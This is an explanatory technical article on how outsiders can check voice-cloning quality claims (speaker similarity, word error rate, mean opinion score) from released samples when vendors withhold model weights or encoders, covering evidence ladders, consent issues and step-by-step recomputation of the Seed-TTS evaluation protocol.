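# Checking voice-cloning claims from released samples when the model is withheld

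## What is voice cloning, and how is it scored?

Voice cloning produces synthetic speech in a particular person's voice. A voice-cloning system turns written text into spoken audio, as any text-to-speech system does, and can also copy a speaker's voice from a recording. It is used in film dubbing, accessibility tools and personalised voice interfaces, but it can also be used for impersonation and fraud, as Jin, Liao and colleagues note in *RVCBench* (2026).

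Developers report the quality of a voice-cloning system with a few standard scores. Some publish the scores and a set of cloned recordings, the released samples, but withhold the model or the part of it that does the cloning. Outsiders cannot run the withheld model or part, but they can score the samples again. How much the new scores show about the model depends on what they measure and exactly what the developer claimed.

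### Zero-shot cloning and fine-tuning

A zero-shot cloning system takes a reference clip (a short recording of a real speaker) and a target text (the sentence the cloned voice will speak). It produces a single recording of that sentence in an imitation of the speaker's voice. *ClonEval* (Christop, Kuczyński and Kubis, 2025), a public benchmark for cloning systems, assumes only these inputs and this output about a model.

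"Zero-shot" means that the developer does no further training for the new speaker. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes VALL-E, a Microsoft model that clones a voice from a three-second clip. A neural audio codec, which is a network that compresses sound and rebuilds it, first turns the clip into codes. Each second of audio becomes 75 frames of eight codes, and each code has 1,024 possible values. A language model takes these codes, together with the phonemes (units of sound) of the clip's transcript and of the target text, and predicts the codes of the new recording. The codec's decoder then turns the predicted codes into a waveform. VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobook speech by about 7,000 people, none of whom were speakers in the tests.

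In fine-tuning, the developer instead collects recordings of one speaker and continues training the model until it reproduces that voice. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (2018) describes two versions. One adjusts only the numbers that represent the speaker, while the other adjusts the whole model, which gives more freedom but overfits on small amounts of audio unless training stops early. Fine-tuning can use much more audio than zero-shot cloning. For *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two models on one to three hours of audio per speaker and ran eight others zero-shot from a single clip and its transcript.

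A score for a fine-tuned model describes one voice, while a zero-shot score is meant to cover speakers absent from the training data. However, papers define these terms differently. Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), in *Voice Cloning*, use "zero-shot" for any cloning without fine-tuning, and "few-shot" for fine-tuning on up to five minutes of audio. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) calls cloning without fine-tuning "zero-shot" if the clip reaches the model only through a speaker encoder, and "one-shot" if the clip also serves as an example in the prompt. MiniMax-Speech got higher similarity scores in the one-shot setting, so anyone comparing two "zero-shot" figures should check which method each one used.

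### Speaker similarity

Speaker similarity, or SIM, measures how close the cloned voice comes to the reference. It starts from speaker embeddings. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers, computed from a recording, that represents who is speaking. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) the list has 192 entries. *MT2KD* (2024) describes how such a list comes about: engineers train a network to identify the speaker of each recording in a large collection, then discard the final layer, which does the identifying, and keep the numbers that fed it. Recordings of one person tend to have embeddings that point in roughly the same direction. The score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, a and b:

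SIM(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score lies between −1 and 1. If embeddings had only two entries, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (6, 8) would score 1, because the score depends only on direction. Speaker verification systems, which check whether a voice belongs to a known person, accept any pair that scores above a set threshold. Cloning evaluations instead report the average score over all pairs of reference clip and clone.

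On LibriSpeech, a corpus of people reading audiobooks, Wang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.754 between genuine recordings of the same speaker. The average was 0.580 for VALL-E's clones and 0.337 for those of an earlier system, YourTTS. *21Codec* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.191 between different people.

These figures are not all on the same scale, though, and a similarity score means little without the name of the embedding model that produced it. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, ran five embedding models over the same Mandarin recordings and clones, and analysed each model separately because distances in one are not directly comparable with distances in another. The five open systems that Christop and colleagues tested on LibriSpeech all scored between 0.88 and 0.91, far above the 0.754 for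 genuine speech. Most of that gap probably arises because *ClonEval* points to a different version of the WavLM speech model from the one behind the VALL-E figures, so it is not good evidence that the clones resemble the speakers more closely than genuine recordings do.

The score also depends on which version of the reference recording is used. Wang and colleagues compared each VALL-E clone with a copy of the reference clip that the codec had compressed and rebuilt. Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023), who presented Meta's cloning model Voicebox, named this measure SIM-r, for "resynthesized", and argued for SIM-o, which compares the clone with the original recording.

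Passing a recording through a codec changes the voice slightly. *RSE-TTS* (2026) put the reference clips of three benchmarks through its codec, and the rebuilt clips scored between 0.873 and 0.948 against the originals, where an identical copy would score 1. Under SIM-r, the clone and the reference may share some of those changes, which would explain why SIM-r tends to be higher than SIM-o. Voicebox, for example, scored 0.681 on SIM-r and 0.662 on SIM-o. The choice of measure can also change the gap between models. In a second test, in which the models continued a recording from its first three seconds, Voicebox led VALL-E by 0.108 on SIM-r and by 0.141 on SIM-o.

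Le and colleagues object to SIM-r because systems that rebuild audio in different ways are scored against different references. SIM-r is also harder for an outsider to compute, because it requires either the codec or the rebuilt clip, and a developer who withholds the model may withhold both. SIM-o requires only the original clip.

### Word error rate

A clone can have the right voice and the wrong words. Word error rate, or WER, tests for that. A speech recognizer transcribes the cloned recording, and the scoring tool compares the transcript with the target text:

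WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the target text. If the target text is "the train leaves at nine tonight" and the transcript reads "the train leaves at five", there is one substitution and one deletion, so the rate is 2/6, or 33%. A lower rate is better, and the rate can exceed 100% if there are enough insertions. For Chinese, evaluators often count characters instead of words.

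The recognizer also makes mistakes on human speech. In Wang and colleagues' test, LibriSpeech recordings had an error rate of 2.2%, against 5.9% for VALL-E. Voicebox later reached 1.9%, below the human figure. Le and colleagues caution that a lower rate means the speech is easier for the recognizer to transcribe, not necessarily that its quality is higher, and that expressive or noisy speech can have a higher rate without being bad.

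*Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes similarity (SIM) as a measure of adherence to the reference audio and word error rate (WER) as a measure of adherence to the text. An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this distinction. When they removed the reference codes from the first stage of VALL-E, SIM fell from 0.585 to 0.236 while WER stayed at 5.9%.

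One system can therefore score better than another on voice similarity but worse on word accuracy, so a comparison needs both scores. *PilotTTS* (2026) collects results on Seed-TTS Eval, a common test set. On the English part of the test, F5-TTS has a lower word error rate than Seed-TTS (1.83% against 2.25%) but also a much lower similarity score (0.647 against 0.762).

### Mean opinion score

To measure how speech sounds to people, researchers ask listeners to rate recordings, usually from 1 to 5. The average rating is the mean opinion score, or MOS. The question varies from study to study. Le and colleagues asked separately about audio quality and similarity to the reference clip, collecting ten ratings for each of 50 recordings per system. Voicebox received 3.78 for quality, compared with 3.98 for genuine recordings.

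Scores from separate listening tests are not directly comparable. Genuine LibriSpeech recordings averaged 4.5 for similarity in Wang and colleagues' test and 4.01 in Le and colleagues', both on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings depend partly on which other systems listeners hear in the same session. Checking a reported MOS would mean repeating the human evaluation. Christop and colleagues consider that infeasible, so *ClonEval* leaves MOS out.

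Listening tests are also slow and expensive. *UTMOS* (2022) presents a cheaper substitute that estimates listeners' ratings from the audio alone. *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026) describes it as one of the most common predictors in speech research. It was trained on ratings of synthetic speech from 187 systems, and its ranking of systems had a correlation above 0.9 with the listeners' ranking. That figure is based on averages for whole systems and does not guarantee a good estimate for any single recording. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022), on the competition UTMOS took part in, found ratings hard to predict for speakers, listeners and systems absent from the training data, and a newly announced cloning model is usually absent from that data.

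Anyone with the same recordings and the same predictor can recompute a predicted MOS, which is an advantage for an outside check. But it is still an estimate, and a bare "MOS 4.3" could be either a score given by listeners or one predicted by an objective model. *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology*, a recommendation from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, provides labels that distinguish the two.

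### What a reported score can claim

Suppose that a developer reports a similarity of 0.75. Three different claims could stand behind the number:

- These recordings score 0.75.
- This model usually produces recordings that score 0.75.
- This model clones voices well.

Checking the claim about the recordings is mostly a matter of calculation, because the claim concerns particular files and a particular scoring tool (the public code and fixed evaluation models that turn recordings into scores). The claim can be true even if the model is poor, since the developer may have published only its best results.

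The claim about usual output is statistical because it covers unpublished recordings, including those the same inputs would produce on another run. VALL-E generates some of its codes by random sampling, and when Wang and colleagues ran it twice on the same clip and text, the recordings differed in length and pace. In another pair, only one recording stressed the word "must". They therefore ran each LibriSpeech experiment three times and reported the average.

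A model's typical performance also depends on its inputs. Jin and colleagues tested 18 open models and found that similarity rose quickly as the reference clip grew from a few seconds to roughly 8 to 12 seconds, then levelled off. They also found markedly more word errors when the target text was long. An average score from short sentences and clean clips may be a poor guide to performance on audiobooks or telephone recordings.

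Whether a model clones voices well depends on what people hear and what they need the voice for, so a similarity score alone can't establish it. Christop and colleagues observe that most of their similarity values exceeded 0.7 and conclude that all the models "effectively cloned the voice", though one system averaged only 0.54 on one of the emotional speech datasets. Listeners may also notice differences that embeddings don't capture. In the Mandarin study by Yang and colleagues, people judged the clones of heavily accented speakers to be less like the originals than the clones of standard speakers were. The embedding distances showed no such difference after the researchers adjusted for the variation among each speaker's genuine recordings.

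One way for an outsider to test a reported score is recomputation, which means scoring the released samples again. This requires the recordings, the reference clips, the target texts and the scoring tool, but not the voice model. Christop and colleagues designed *ClonEval* so that an outsider without access to a model can reproduce the reported results if the vendor releases the cloned samples. Since the files do not change, a careful recomputation should come very close to the reported score, and a large discrepancy needs an explanation.

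Regeneration means making new samples with the voice model and scoring those. The new score will not exactly match even an honest report, because the random draws differ. But regeneration gives evidence about the model's usual output, and the tester can choose speakers and texts that the developer did not select. Recomputation limits the tester to the released samples, so its result can match the reported score perfectly even when the model's usual output is worse. Regeneration requires someone who can run the model, however. Le and colleagues had to leave VALL-E out of their listening test because the model was not available.

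## What do vendors withhold, and what do they publish instead?

ByteDance, MiniMax and PatientDesk have not released the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of Seed-TTS, MiniMax-Speech and Alania-2. Mistral AI and Kyutai have each released most of a model but withheld the component that converts a reference clip into input for the rest of the model. In both cases, outsiders cannot clone a voice of their choice on their own machines, so they have to judge the cloning claim from what the vendor did publish.

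### Reasons for withholding

In its public repository for the Seed-TTS Eval test set, ByteDance cites AI safety as its reason for not releasing the code or weights of Seed-TTS, and it points readers to its own products. The repository contains the reference clips, the target texts and the scripts that compute word error rate and similarity, and other developers now use them routinely. It does not contain the clones that Seed-TTS made from those inputs. ByteDance has published only selected demonstrations. Anyone can therefore use the scripts to score a model they can run, but they cannot recompute the averages that ByteDance reported for Seed-TTS.

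In July 2025 Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, released the weights of Kyutai TTS 1.6B but withheld the voice embedding model, which converts a ten-second sample of a speaker into the numbers that control the generated voice. Kyutai (2025) said it was holding back direct cloning "to prevent abuse", and on the project page it adds that it wants people's voices cloned only with their consent. Users instead choose from hundreds of voices whose embeddings the laboratory computed in advance.

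Kyutai explains on the model card that it did not rely on watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify audio as synthetic, because users of an open model can easily turn watermarking off. In Kyutai's early experiments, passing audio through its own codec also removed the watermarks that existing systems use. As evidence of cloning quality, Kyutai published some demonstration clips and averages over 15 English and 15 French news articles, including an English similarity score of 77.1 out of 100.

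Kyutai has since changed its approach. Its Pocket TTS, released in January 2026, can clone a voice from any audio sample when users run it on their own machines, according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page.

Mistral's Voxtral TTS, released in March 2026, has public weights, but they lack the encoder that processes a reference clip, and an attempt to clone a new voice ends in an error message, according to vLLM's *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide to running the model. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that listeners preferred the model's clones to those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, a commercial rival, in 68.4% of blind comparisons. The study also compared the two systems' default voices, and listeners preferred Voxtral's in 58.3% of those comparisons. An outsider with the weights and a panel of listeners could attempt something like the default-voice comparison using the preset voices, but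 couldn't repeat the cloning comparison, where Mistral reports the larger win, without the encoder.

Mistral AI's model card, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, says that the 20 preset voices come from datasets with a non-commercial licence, which the model inherits. The licence explains the limits on commercial use but not the missing encoder, which the card doesn't mention. Business interest is a plausible explanation for the missing encoder, since Mistral AI directs anyone who wants a custom voice to its own AI Studio. Slator's trade-press article, *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*, reports that commercial users pay $0.016 per 1,000 characters through Mistral's API, which returns audio without giving them the model. Mistral AI included demonstration audio in its announcement, but the model card offers no clones from the test sets used for the reported scores.

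Leaving out an encoder is also an imperfect safeguard. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models* (2026) found that withholding the encoder of another partly released system did not fully prevent voice cloning.

MiniMax sells access to MiniMax-Speech through an API, so it probably withholds the model for commercial reasons. It has published a multilingual test set of reference clips and target texts, which Mistral used to evaluate Voxtral. MiniMax has released its own clones only as demonstrations.

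PatientDesk, a company that sells Turkish speech synthesis, gives no explicit reason for withholding its model's weights. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) state in *Alania-2* that they do not release the weights and that customers can use the model through the company's API. They also warn that cloning without agreement can enable fraud, harassment and disinformation, but do not link this warning to withholding the weights. Their list of public files includes no cloned recordings of real speakers. None of the five vendors appears to have published its clones for a whole test set.

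### A ladder of evidence

The material that vendors publish forms a ladder. Each rung lets an outsider check something that the rung below leaves to trust.

| What the vendor provides | What an outsider can check | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| An average alone | Whether the figure is plausible beside other reported averages | The recordings, the scoring and the arithmetic |
| Per-clip records | The arithmetic, the spread of scores and any gaps in the test | That each transcript and score matches a recording |
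| The recordings, with their inputs | The transcripts and scores, and how the clones sound | How the vendor made and chose the recordings |
| An API that accepts any reference clip | Results for new speakers and texts, over repeated runs | Which model and what extra processing the service uses |
| The full weights | The model's behaviour under settings the outsider controls | That the published scores came from these weights |

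Readers who have only an average can do little more than compare it with other averages, and even that can mislead. For example, *JoyVoice* (2025), which presents another speech system, lists MiniMax-Speech with an English similarity of 0.738 in a table of zero-shot results. The row does not show whether the figure comes from MiniMax's zero-shot or one-shot setting.

Weights without an encoder have no obvious place on the ladder. An outsider can generate any amount of speech in Kyutai's or Mistral's preset voices and, where the source recordings are public, compare it with the original speakers. This tests how well the model reproduces voices the vendor picked, but it can't test new speakers. Zero-shot claims are about new speakers, so an API that accepts any clip is more useful for checking such a claim than incomplete weights are.

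The drawback of an API is that the vendor can change what runs behind it. The *Alania-2* results are for a release from October 2026. Saygili and colleagues disclose that the service later began generating each piece of audio in 6 steps instead of 10, and that a fine-tuned successor replaced the model on 11 October. Anyone who calls the API now is testing a different system from the one reported.

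Even with a model's full weights, outsiders can't be sure how a published score was produced. The developer of EMA Lightning, a small open Turkish model, reported a word error rate of 0.92%. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026, *Antalia-2 Mini*) ran the released package and measured 1.04% on one test setup and 1.00% on another. The developer's figure came from a release candidate with its own text normalizer, which rewrites numbers and abbreviations as words. Because the package was public, they could run the model and find a likely reason for the gap. With only the published average, they would not have known the gap existed.

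### PatientDesk's public result files

PatientDesk ran 15 Turkish systems on Freya-TR-Eval, a public benchmark of 495 sentences, with three readings of each sentence. These included its own systems and closed models from other companies, such as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS. *Antalia-2 Mini*, a paper by Saygili and colleagues named after PatientDesk's small open model, lists the public results as a summary file with 20 rows of scores and per-clip records that give the transcript, scores and timing for each recording.

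A reader can reportedly recompute all 20 rows exactly from the per-clip records, including the rows for closed systems. Word error rate is the total number of errors in all the transcripts divided by the total number of words. Version 1.0.1 of Antalia-2 Mini made 128 errors in 11,751 words, which gives the reported 1.09%. Repeating this calculation doesn't require access to the speech model or a speech recognizer.

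Unlike an average, the records also show which sentences produced errors. Ten sentences repeatedly did so for Antalia-2 Mini and for all eight of the other leading entries in the comparison, and they account for 42 of Antalia-2 Mini's 128 word errors. When so many systems fail on the same sentence, the recognizer or the scoring rules are a likelier cause than the voices, so about a third of the model's error rate may have little to do with its speech.

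But the records cannot show that a transcript is right. PatientDesk lists no audio among these files, so outsiders can't listen to the recordings or rerun the recognizer. The totals would still agree if a transcript were wrong or someone had altered it. This matters even with an honest vendor, because a few transcripts changed when PatientDesk re-scored one set of recordings.

Saygili and colleagues ran into the same limit. They found 16 sentences on which Antalia-2 Mini failed repeatedly and EMA Lightning did not. In one of them, the recognizer wrote *Şorbanın* for *Çorbanın* in all three readings. From the transcripts, 12 of the 16 looked like real pronunciation errors, but nobody had listened to the recordings to check. A reader can regenerate the sentences with an open model such as this one and listen to them. With a closed model, the reader can only request new recordings from the API,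 which may no longer serve the same version.

The benchmark measures intelligibility, and the public records add predicted MOS and speed, but none of this covers voice cloning. The cloning results in *Alania-2* come from separate tests. In one, Saygili and colleagues cloned four speakers, using five texts and three random seeds for each, for a total of 60 recordings per method. Average similarity was 0.659 for instant clones, made from a short reference clip, and 0.772 for what the company calls professional clones, fine-tuned on one to five minutes of speech. The lists of public files include neither the recordings nor the per-clip scores behind these averages.

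PatientDesk is therefore on the second rung for intelligibility but on the first for cloning, apart from what a tester could learn through its API. The company has also released 3,411 hours of synthetic speech, but only in designed voices, which the teacher model created from text descriptions. There is no real speaker to compare these voices with, so testers cannot use this release to check a claim about cloning real people.

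### The minimum release package

To let outsiders recompute a cloning score from the recordings, and know what the result refers to, a vendor needs to publish:

- every recording in the test, including the bad ones;
- the reference clips, in the form that the scoring tool read;
- the target texts;
- a list that pairs each recording with its clip and text;
- the version and settings of the scoring tool;
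- the version of the voice model, including any processing of its output;
- the random seeds, which are the starting numbers for the model's random choices;
- the rule for failed clips.

The first four items are clearly feasible. *Synthetic Twins* (2026) used three open systems to clone the speakers of 743 Turkish recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech. The clones are public, and each one keeps the identifier of its genuine counterpart, so the file names serve as a pairing list. Without such a list, an outsider could compare a clone with the wrong speaker and get a low score that doesn't reflect the model's performance.

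Naming the predictor without its settings is not enough, because settings can reverse a result. Saygili and colleagues used UTMOS to compute a predicted MOS for Antalia-2 Mini and EMA Lightning. On full-band audio, EMA Lightning scored 3.30 and Antalia-2 Mini scored 3.18. After they reduced the recordings to an 8 kHz sampling rate, as the benchmark recommends, Antalia-2 Mini scored 3.05 and EMA Lightning scored 2.88.

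A version number has to cover more than the weights. Versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 of Antalia-2 Mini have identical weights and differ only in the final sound processing, yet their predicted MOS on the public benchmark is 3.25 and 3.18. The records for each version also need to stay available. *Alania-2* gives a word error rate of 1.05% for version 1.0.0, but Saygili and colleagues note that the public results file now covers version 1.0.1 instead. A reader who recomputes the score from the current file will get 1.09% and could mistakenly conclude that the earlier figure was wrong.

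Seeds don't help with recomputation, because the recordings already exist. They become useful if an auditor later gains access to the model and wants to make the same recordings again. PatientDesk derived each seed on its public benchmark from the sentence number and the reading number. A formula like this also leaves a vendor less room to try many seeds and report the best result, though only someone who can run the model can confirm that the vendor followed it.

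The rule for scoring failed clips can change a score more than any of these settings. Suppose a test has 100 sentences of equal length, and 98 of the cloned clips each have a word error rate of 1% while the other two are silent. The reported rate is 1% if the vendor drops the silent clips and 2.98% if it counts every missing word as an error.

A vendor's service may also regenerate audio that fails its checks. PatientDesk's service rejects a piece of audio if, for example, it is empty, contains a pause of more than a second or runs too long for its text. The service then generates the piece again with a new seed, up to twice, and keeps the best attempt. Saygili and colleagues report that these checks and retries lowered the word error rate on the benchmark from 1.51% to 1.44%. Both figures are legitimate, but only the first measures the model by itself.

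### Consent and the release of clones

The recordings are the most useful item in the package and the hardest to publish. A clone of a real person's voice sounds like that person saying something they never said. Once it is public, anyone can copy it, remove the label and use it elsewhere.

Some researchers keep their clones private. For *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of nine English-speaking and four Czech public figures from public recordings and asked forensic voice examiners to assess the results. They did not release the clones "because the cloned voices could be misused".

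Their findings support the decision. One examiner compared the Czech recordings with genuine speech using a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the same speaker over a different one. Genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388. Two of the four fully synthetic ElevenLabs recordings fell within that range, at 32.7 and 14.9, and the examiner did not flag either as possibly synthetic in the conclusions. This is a small case study with one examiner, but it shows that a published clone could pass for evidence against the person it imitates.

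Vendors may also withhold clones of ordinary speakers in public datasets. Common Voice recordings carry a CC0 dedication, which waives copyright, so a vendor can copy and republish a reference clip. But the volunteers who made the recordings may not have expected to hear their voices reading new sentences. Some researchers do publish clones of such speakers, as in the *Synthetic Twins* release, but a vendor with a more convincing model, or with lawyers to consult, may decide not to.

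A vendor can allow checks without full publication by giving recordings only to people who identify themselves and accept conditions. Kyutai gates its Pocket TTS model this way, requiring users to log in and review the conditions before they get it. A vendor could do the same with a set of clones, under terms that permit scoring and forbid redistribution. But this depends on people keeping their word, and it lets the vendor decide who may check its claims.

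A stricter approach is to withhold the audio altogether. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), a study of Japanese voice actors, does not redistribute the clones it generated. It instead offers replicators voice embeddings, under an agreement that limits their use to verification. Embeddings allow more checking than a list of finished scores, but much less than the audio would. A replicator who has the embeddings for both recordings can recompute each similarity score, but cannot confirm that an embedding came from the recording in question, try a different embedding model or measure word errors.

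The other approach is to use speakers who have consented. Kyutai collects donated voices for its public repository. Its *Unmute Voice Donation Project Terms of Use* (2025) require donors to be adults and to submit their own voice. Donors allow Kyutai to publish the recording and its embedding under an open licence, and acknowledge that others may generate speech the donors did not authorise. If donors later withdraw consent, Kyutai tries to remove the data from its internal databases and any pending release, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Kyutai also offers several character voices performed by the actor Alba MacKenna and a selection from the volunteer audiobook project LibriVox, each with a stated licence.

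Consent for an outside check could be much narrower than this. A speaker might agree only to the publication of clones that read a fixed list of harmless sentences and are clearly marked as synthetic. PatientDesk's cloning tests already rely partly on consenting contributors to a Turkish speech corpus, but consent to a test does not automatically include consent to publish the clones. A vendor would need to ask for both at the start.

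Consent rules can also restrict testing through an API. For a professional clone, PatientDesk requires the owner of the voice to read a random sentence aloud and checks that the voice matches the uploaded recordings. In a trial with 13 consenting speakers, Saygili and colleagues found that the chosen threshold rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of pairs from different people. An auditor would therefore need each speaker to take part in person. Instant clones require only a statement that the speaker has consented, which makes them easier to test and to abuse.

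Relying on consenting speakers limits the evidence. The group will probably be small, and a vendor that recruits it also chooses the voices and the recording conditions. Outsiders could easily recompute a high score on 20 professional speakers in a quiet studio, but they would learn little from it about how well the model clones someone with a strong regional accent from a telephone recording.

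## How is a reported score recomputed from released samples?

An outputs-only audit is an outside check that uses released samples and a scoring tool, without access to the model. The auditor checks that the set of recordings is complete, matches each recording to its reference clip and target text, scores it, and compares the average score with the vendor's figure. Most of these steps are simple, but a mistake in any of them can produce a false alarm or a false match.

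The auditor should choose the exact scoring tool before looking at any results, to avoid the temptation to try different settings until the recomputed score matches the reported one. Peng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SURE-EVAL*, point out that identical outputs can receive different scores if the text normalization or the metric's code changes. Their evaluation framework therefore records the specific version of every scoring component rather than "latest".

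A metric's name rarely identifies the tool used to compute it. *VERSA* (Shi, Shim and colleagues, 2025) presents a general scoring toolkit with seven variants of word error rate based on the recognizer Whisper and 15 variants of speaker similarity. A benchmark's name can be just as vague. EvalScope's *Seed-TTS-Eval* uses the same test items as ByteDance's benchmark, but it lets the user choose the recognizer and doesn't measure speaker similarity by default. One of its sample configurations uses a preset OpenAI voice, so the resulting score would not measure cloning.

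### The Seed-TTS evaluation protocol

ByteDance introduced the Seed-TTS Eval test set and its scoring method in *Seed-TTS* (2024). *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) reports a word error rate of 1.51% and a similarity of 0.738 on the English part of the set. ByteDance has not released its own clones, but enough of the protocol is public to show how an audit of a full set would work.

Each test item consists of a reference clip, 3 to 20 seconds long, and a target text. The English items come from Common Voice and the Mandarin ones from DiDiSpeech, both public collections. ByteDance chose items for which the reference speaker had also recorded the target text, so every clone has a matching real recording.

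The protocol transcribes English with OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and Mandarin with Paraformer. It computes speaker embeddings with a large version of WavLM fine-tuned for speaker verification. It compares each clone with the original reference clip, so its similarity score is a SIM-o.

*Seed-TTS* reports these results for the model and for the genuine recordings:

| Recordings | English WER | English SIM | Mandarin error rate | Mandarin SIM |
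|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-TTS clones | 2.249% | 0.762 | 1.115% | 0.796 |
| Genuine speech | 2.143% | 0.730 | 1.254% | 0.750 |

The genuine recordings in the lower row are public, so an auditor can test their installation by scoring these first. If the English recordings score close to 2.143% and 0.730, the tool probably works as intended. Otherwise, the auditor should find the fault before scoring any clones.

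*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) took a similar precaution before scoring other companies' open models with an additional embedding model, ERes2Net. It checked that the error rates and WavLM similarities it measured for those models closely matched the published ones. An auditor who has only the outputs cannot run the models, but can use the genuine recordings for the same purpose.

In the upper row, the clones are more similar to the reference clips than the speakers' own other recordings are. *Seed-TTS* attributes this to the model copying speaking style and background noise from the reference clip, while two recordings of the same person can differ in both. A similarity score above the human figure is therefore no reason to suspect an error in the audit.

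### Checking and matching the files

An auditor needs the official list of items to know whether a set of released samples is complete. *Seed-TTS* gives round numbers, 1,000 English samples and 2,000 Mandarin, but the standard lists in *seed-tts-eval*, a public copy of the test set, have 1,088 English items and 2,020 Mandarin. A vendor that released 1,000 English clones would match the paper's description but be missing 88 items.

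The copy also contains lists for harder tests, including 400 Mandarin tongue twisters and repetitive sentences. In two other lists, with 1,086 English and 2,018 Mandarin items, the reference clip and the recording of the target text come from different people. The vendor has to make clear in its report which list it used.

Each line of a standard list has four parts: an identifier, the transcript of the reference clip, the location of that clip and the target text. In one English item, the target text is "Get the trust fund to the bank early." The identifier joins the Common Voice numbers of the reference clip and the speaker's own reading of the target text.

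Zhu and Kang (2025), two developers at Xiaomi, published a word-error script that follows ByteDance's. It goes through the list line by line, looks for a recording with the matching identifier and stops if there isn't one. It therefore catches missing files but ignores extra ones. The folder of genuine English recordings in the public copy has 1,092 files for 1,088 items. An auditor should compare the names in both directions, not just count the files, and ask about any recording that isn't on the list, since it might be a second attempt at an item.

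An auditor has to match recordings by the full identifier. Matching by the reference clip's number alone would pair some clones with the right voice but the wrong text, because items can share a clip. The English items draw on only 1,007 reference clips, so at least 81 items reuse another item's clip. The Mandarin set averages two items per clip.

The auditor next searches for duplicates. Comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from each file's contents, finds exact copies in seconds because identical files have the same hash. This misses copies saved in another format or at a different volume. To find those, the auditor can convert all the recordings to one format, adjust them to the same loudness and compare the waveforms.

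The search should cover the reference clips and the genuine recordings of the target text as well as the released samples, because a supposed clone might be a copy of one of those recordings. A copy of its own reference clip, produced by a software bug for instance, would get an almost perfect similarity score. A genuine recording could also be scored as a clone by accident. In *eval seedtts testset*, the scoring script for the open model F5-TTS, one line sets the folder of recordings to score, and the commented-out line above it points to the genuine recordings.

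Some of these faults leave a recognisable pattern in the scores:

| Fault | Similarity for the item | Word error rate for the item |
|---|---|---|
| The file is a copy of the reference clip | 1 or very close to it | High |
| The auditor compared the clone with another speaker's clip | Low | Normal |
| The auditor compared the transcript with the wrong text | Normal | High |
| The file is the genuine recording of the target text | Typical of human speech | Low |

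The last fault is the hardest to notice, because both scores look like those of an excellent clone. Only a direct comparison with the genuine recordings would reveal it. Those recordings are public for this test, but a vendor that uses its own test speakers might not release any.

### From recording to score

The recognizers and the embedding model take mono 16 kHz audio, which has one channel and 16,000 measurements per second. Many voice models produce 24 kHz audio, so their clips need to be resampled. Zhu and Kang's script resamples English recordings but doesn't combine two channels, so the auditor needs to convert any stereo files to mono first.

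Zhu and Kang resample audio with a function from the SciPy library, while *VERSA* uses the librosa library. An auditor should use the resampling method in the vendor's stated tool and should not trim silence or remove noise, because the vendor's score presumably includes the effects of that silence and noise. It's also worth keeping the original files for any later checks.

The auditor then computes the similarity between each clone and its reference clip, using the embedding model the vendor names. Another model can give a very different figure. Peng and colleagues used three models to score the same English recordings from F5-TTS. The similarity was 0.67 with the WavLM model from the Seed-TTS protocol, 0.75 with a version of ECAPA-TDNN and 0.81 with ERes2Net.

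The order of the systems also changed. The open system dots.tts scored higher than IndexTTS2 with WavLM (0.76 to 0.70) but lower with ERes2Net (0.78 to 0.86). An auditor who loaded the wrong model could therefore conclude that a vendor's figure was wrong and that the vendor had misrepresented its rank.

To count word errors, the auditor transcribes each clone and normalizes both the transcript and the target text so that differences in spelling conventions don't count as mistakes. For English, Zhu and Kang's script sets Whisper to English, removes all punctuation except apostrophes, and converts the text to lower case. For Mandarin, it converts the transcript to simplified characters and puts a space between characters so that each character counts as a word.

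These rules count some correct speech as wrong. The script deletes hyphens without leaving a space, so "a well-known actor" in the target text becomes "a wellknown actor". If the recognizer writes "a well known actor", the script counts one substitution and one insertion, which is two errors in three words. The script also doesn't convert numerals, so "20" in a transcript counts as an error if the target text has "twenty".

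An auditor should leave such errors in, because the recomputation tests whether the stated method gives the stated number, and a better normalizer would change the method. Keon Lee's *evaluate-zero-shot-tts*, a public scoring package for tests on LibriSpeech, uses an NVIDIA text normalizer and a different recognizer, HuBERT-Large, for English. Its error rates may be just as reasonable as those of the Seed-TTS protocol, but a mismatch between the two would be weak evidence that the vendor was dishonest. If the auditor thinks the vendor's rules are unfair, they can report a second score with better rules beside the first.

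Zhu and Kang's script can save each clip's file name, error rate, normalized texts, and numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions. The auditor should keep this record and add each clip's similarity score, because per-clip results are the quickest way to find the source of a disagreement.

### Two ways to average word errors

There are two common ways to combine the word errors of many clips, and they can give very different results. Suppose that one clip has one error in ten words and another has one error in two words. The error rates are 10% and 50%. Averaging by clip gives

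(10% + 50%) / 2 = 30%.

Pooling adds up the errors and the words before dividing:

(1 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 16.7%.

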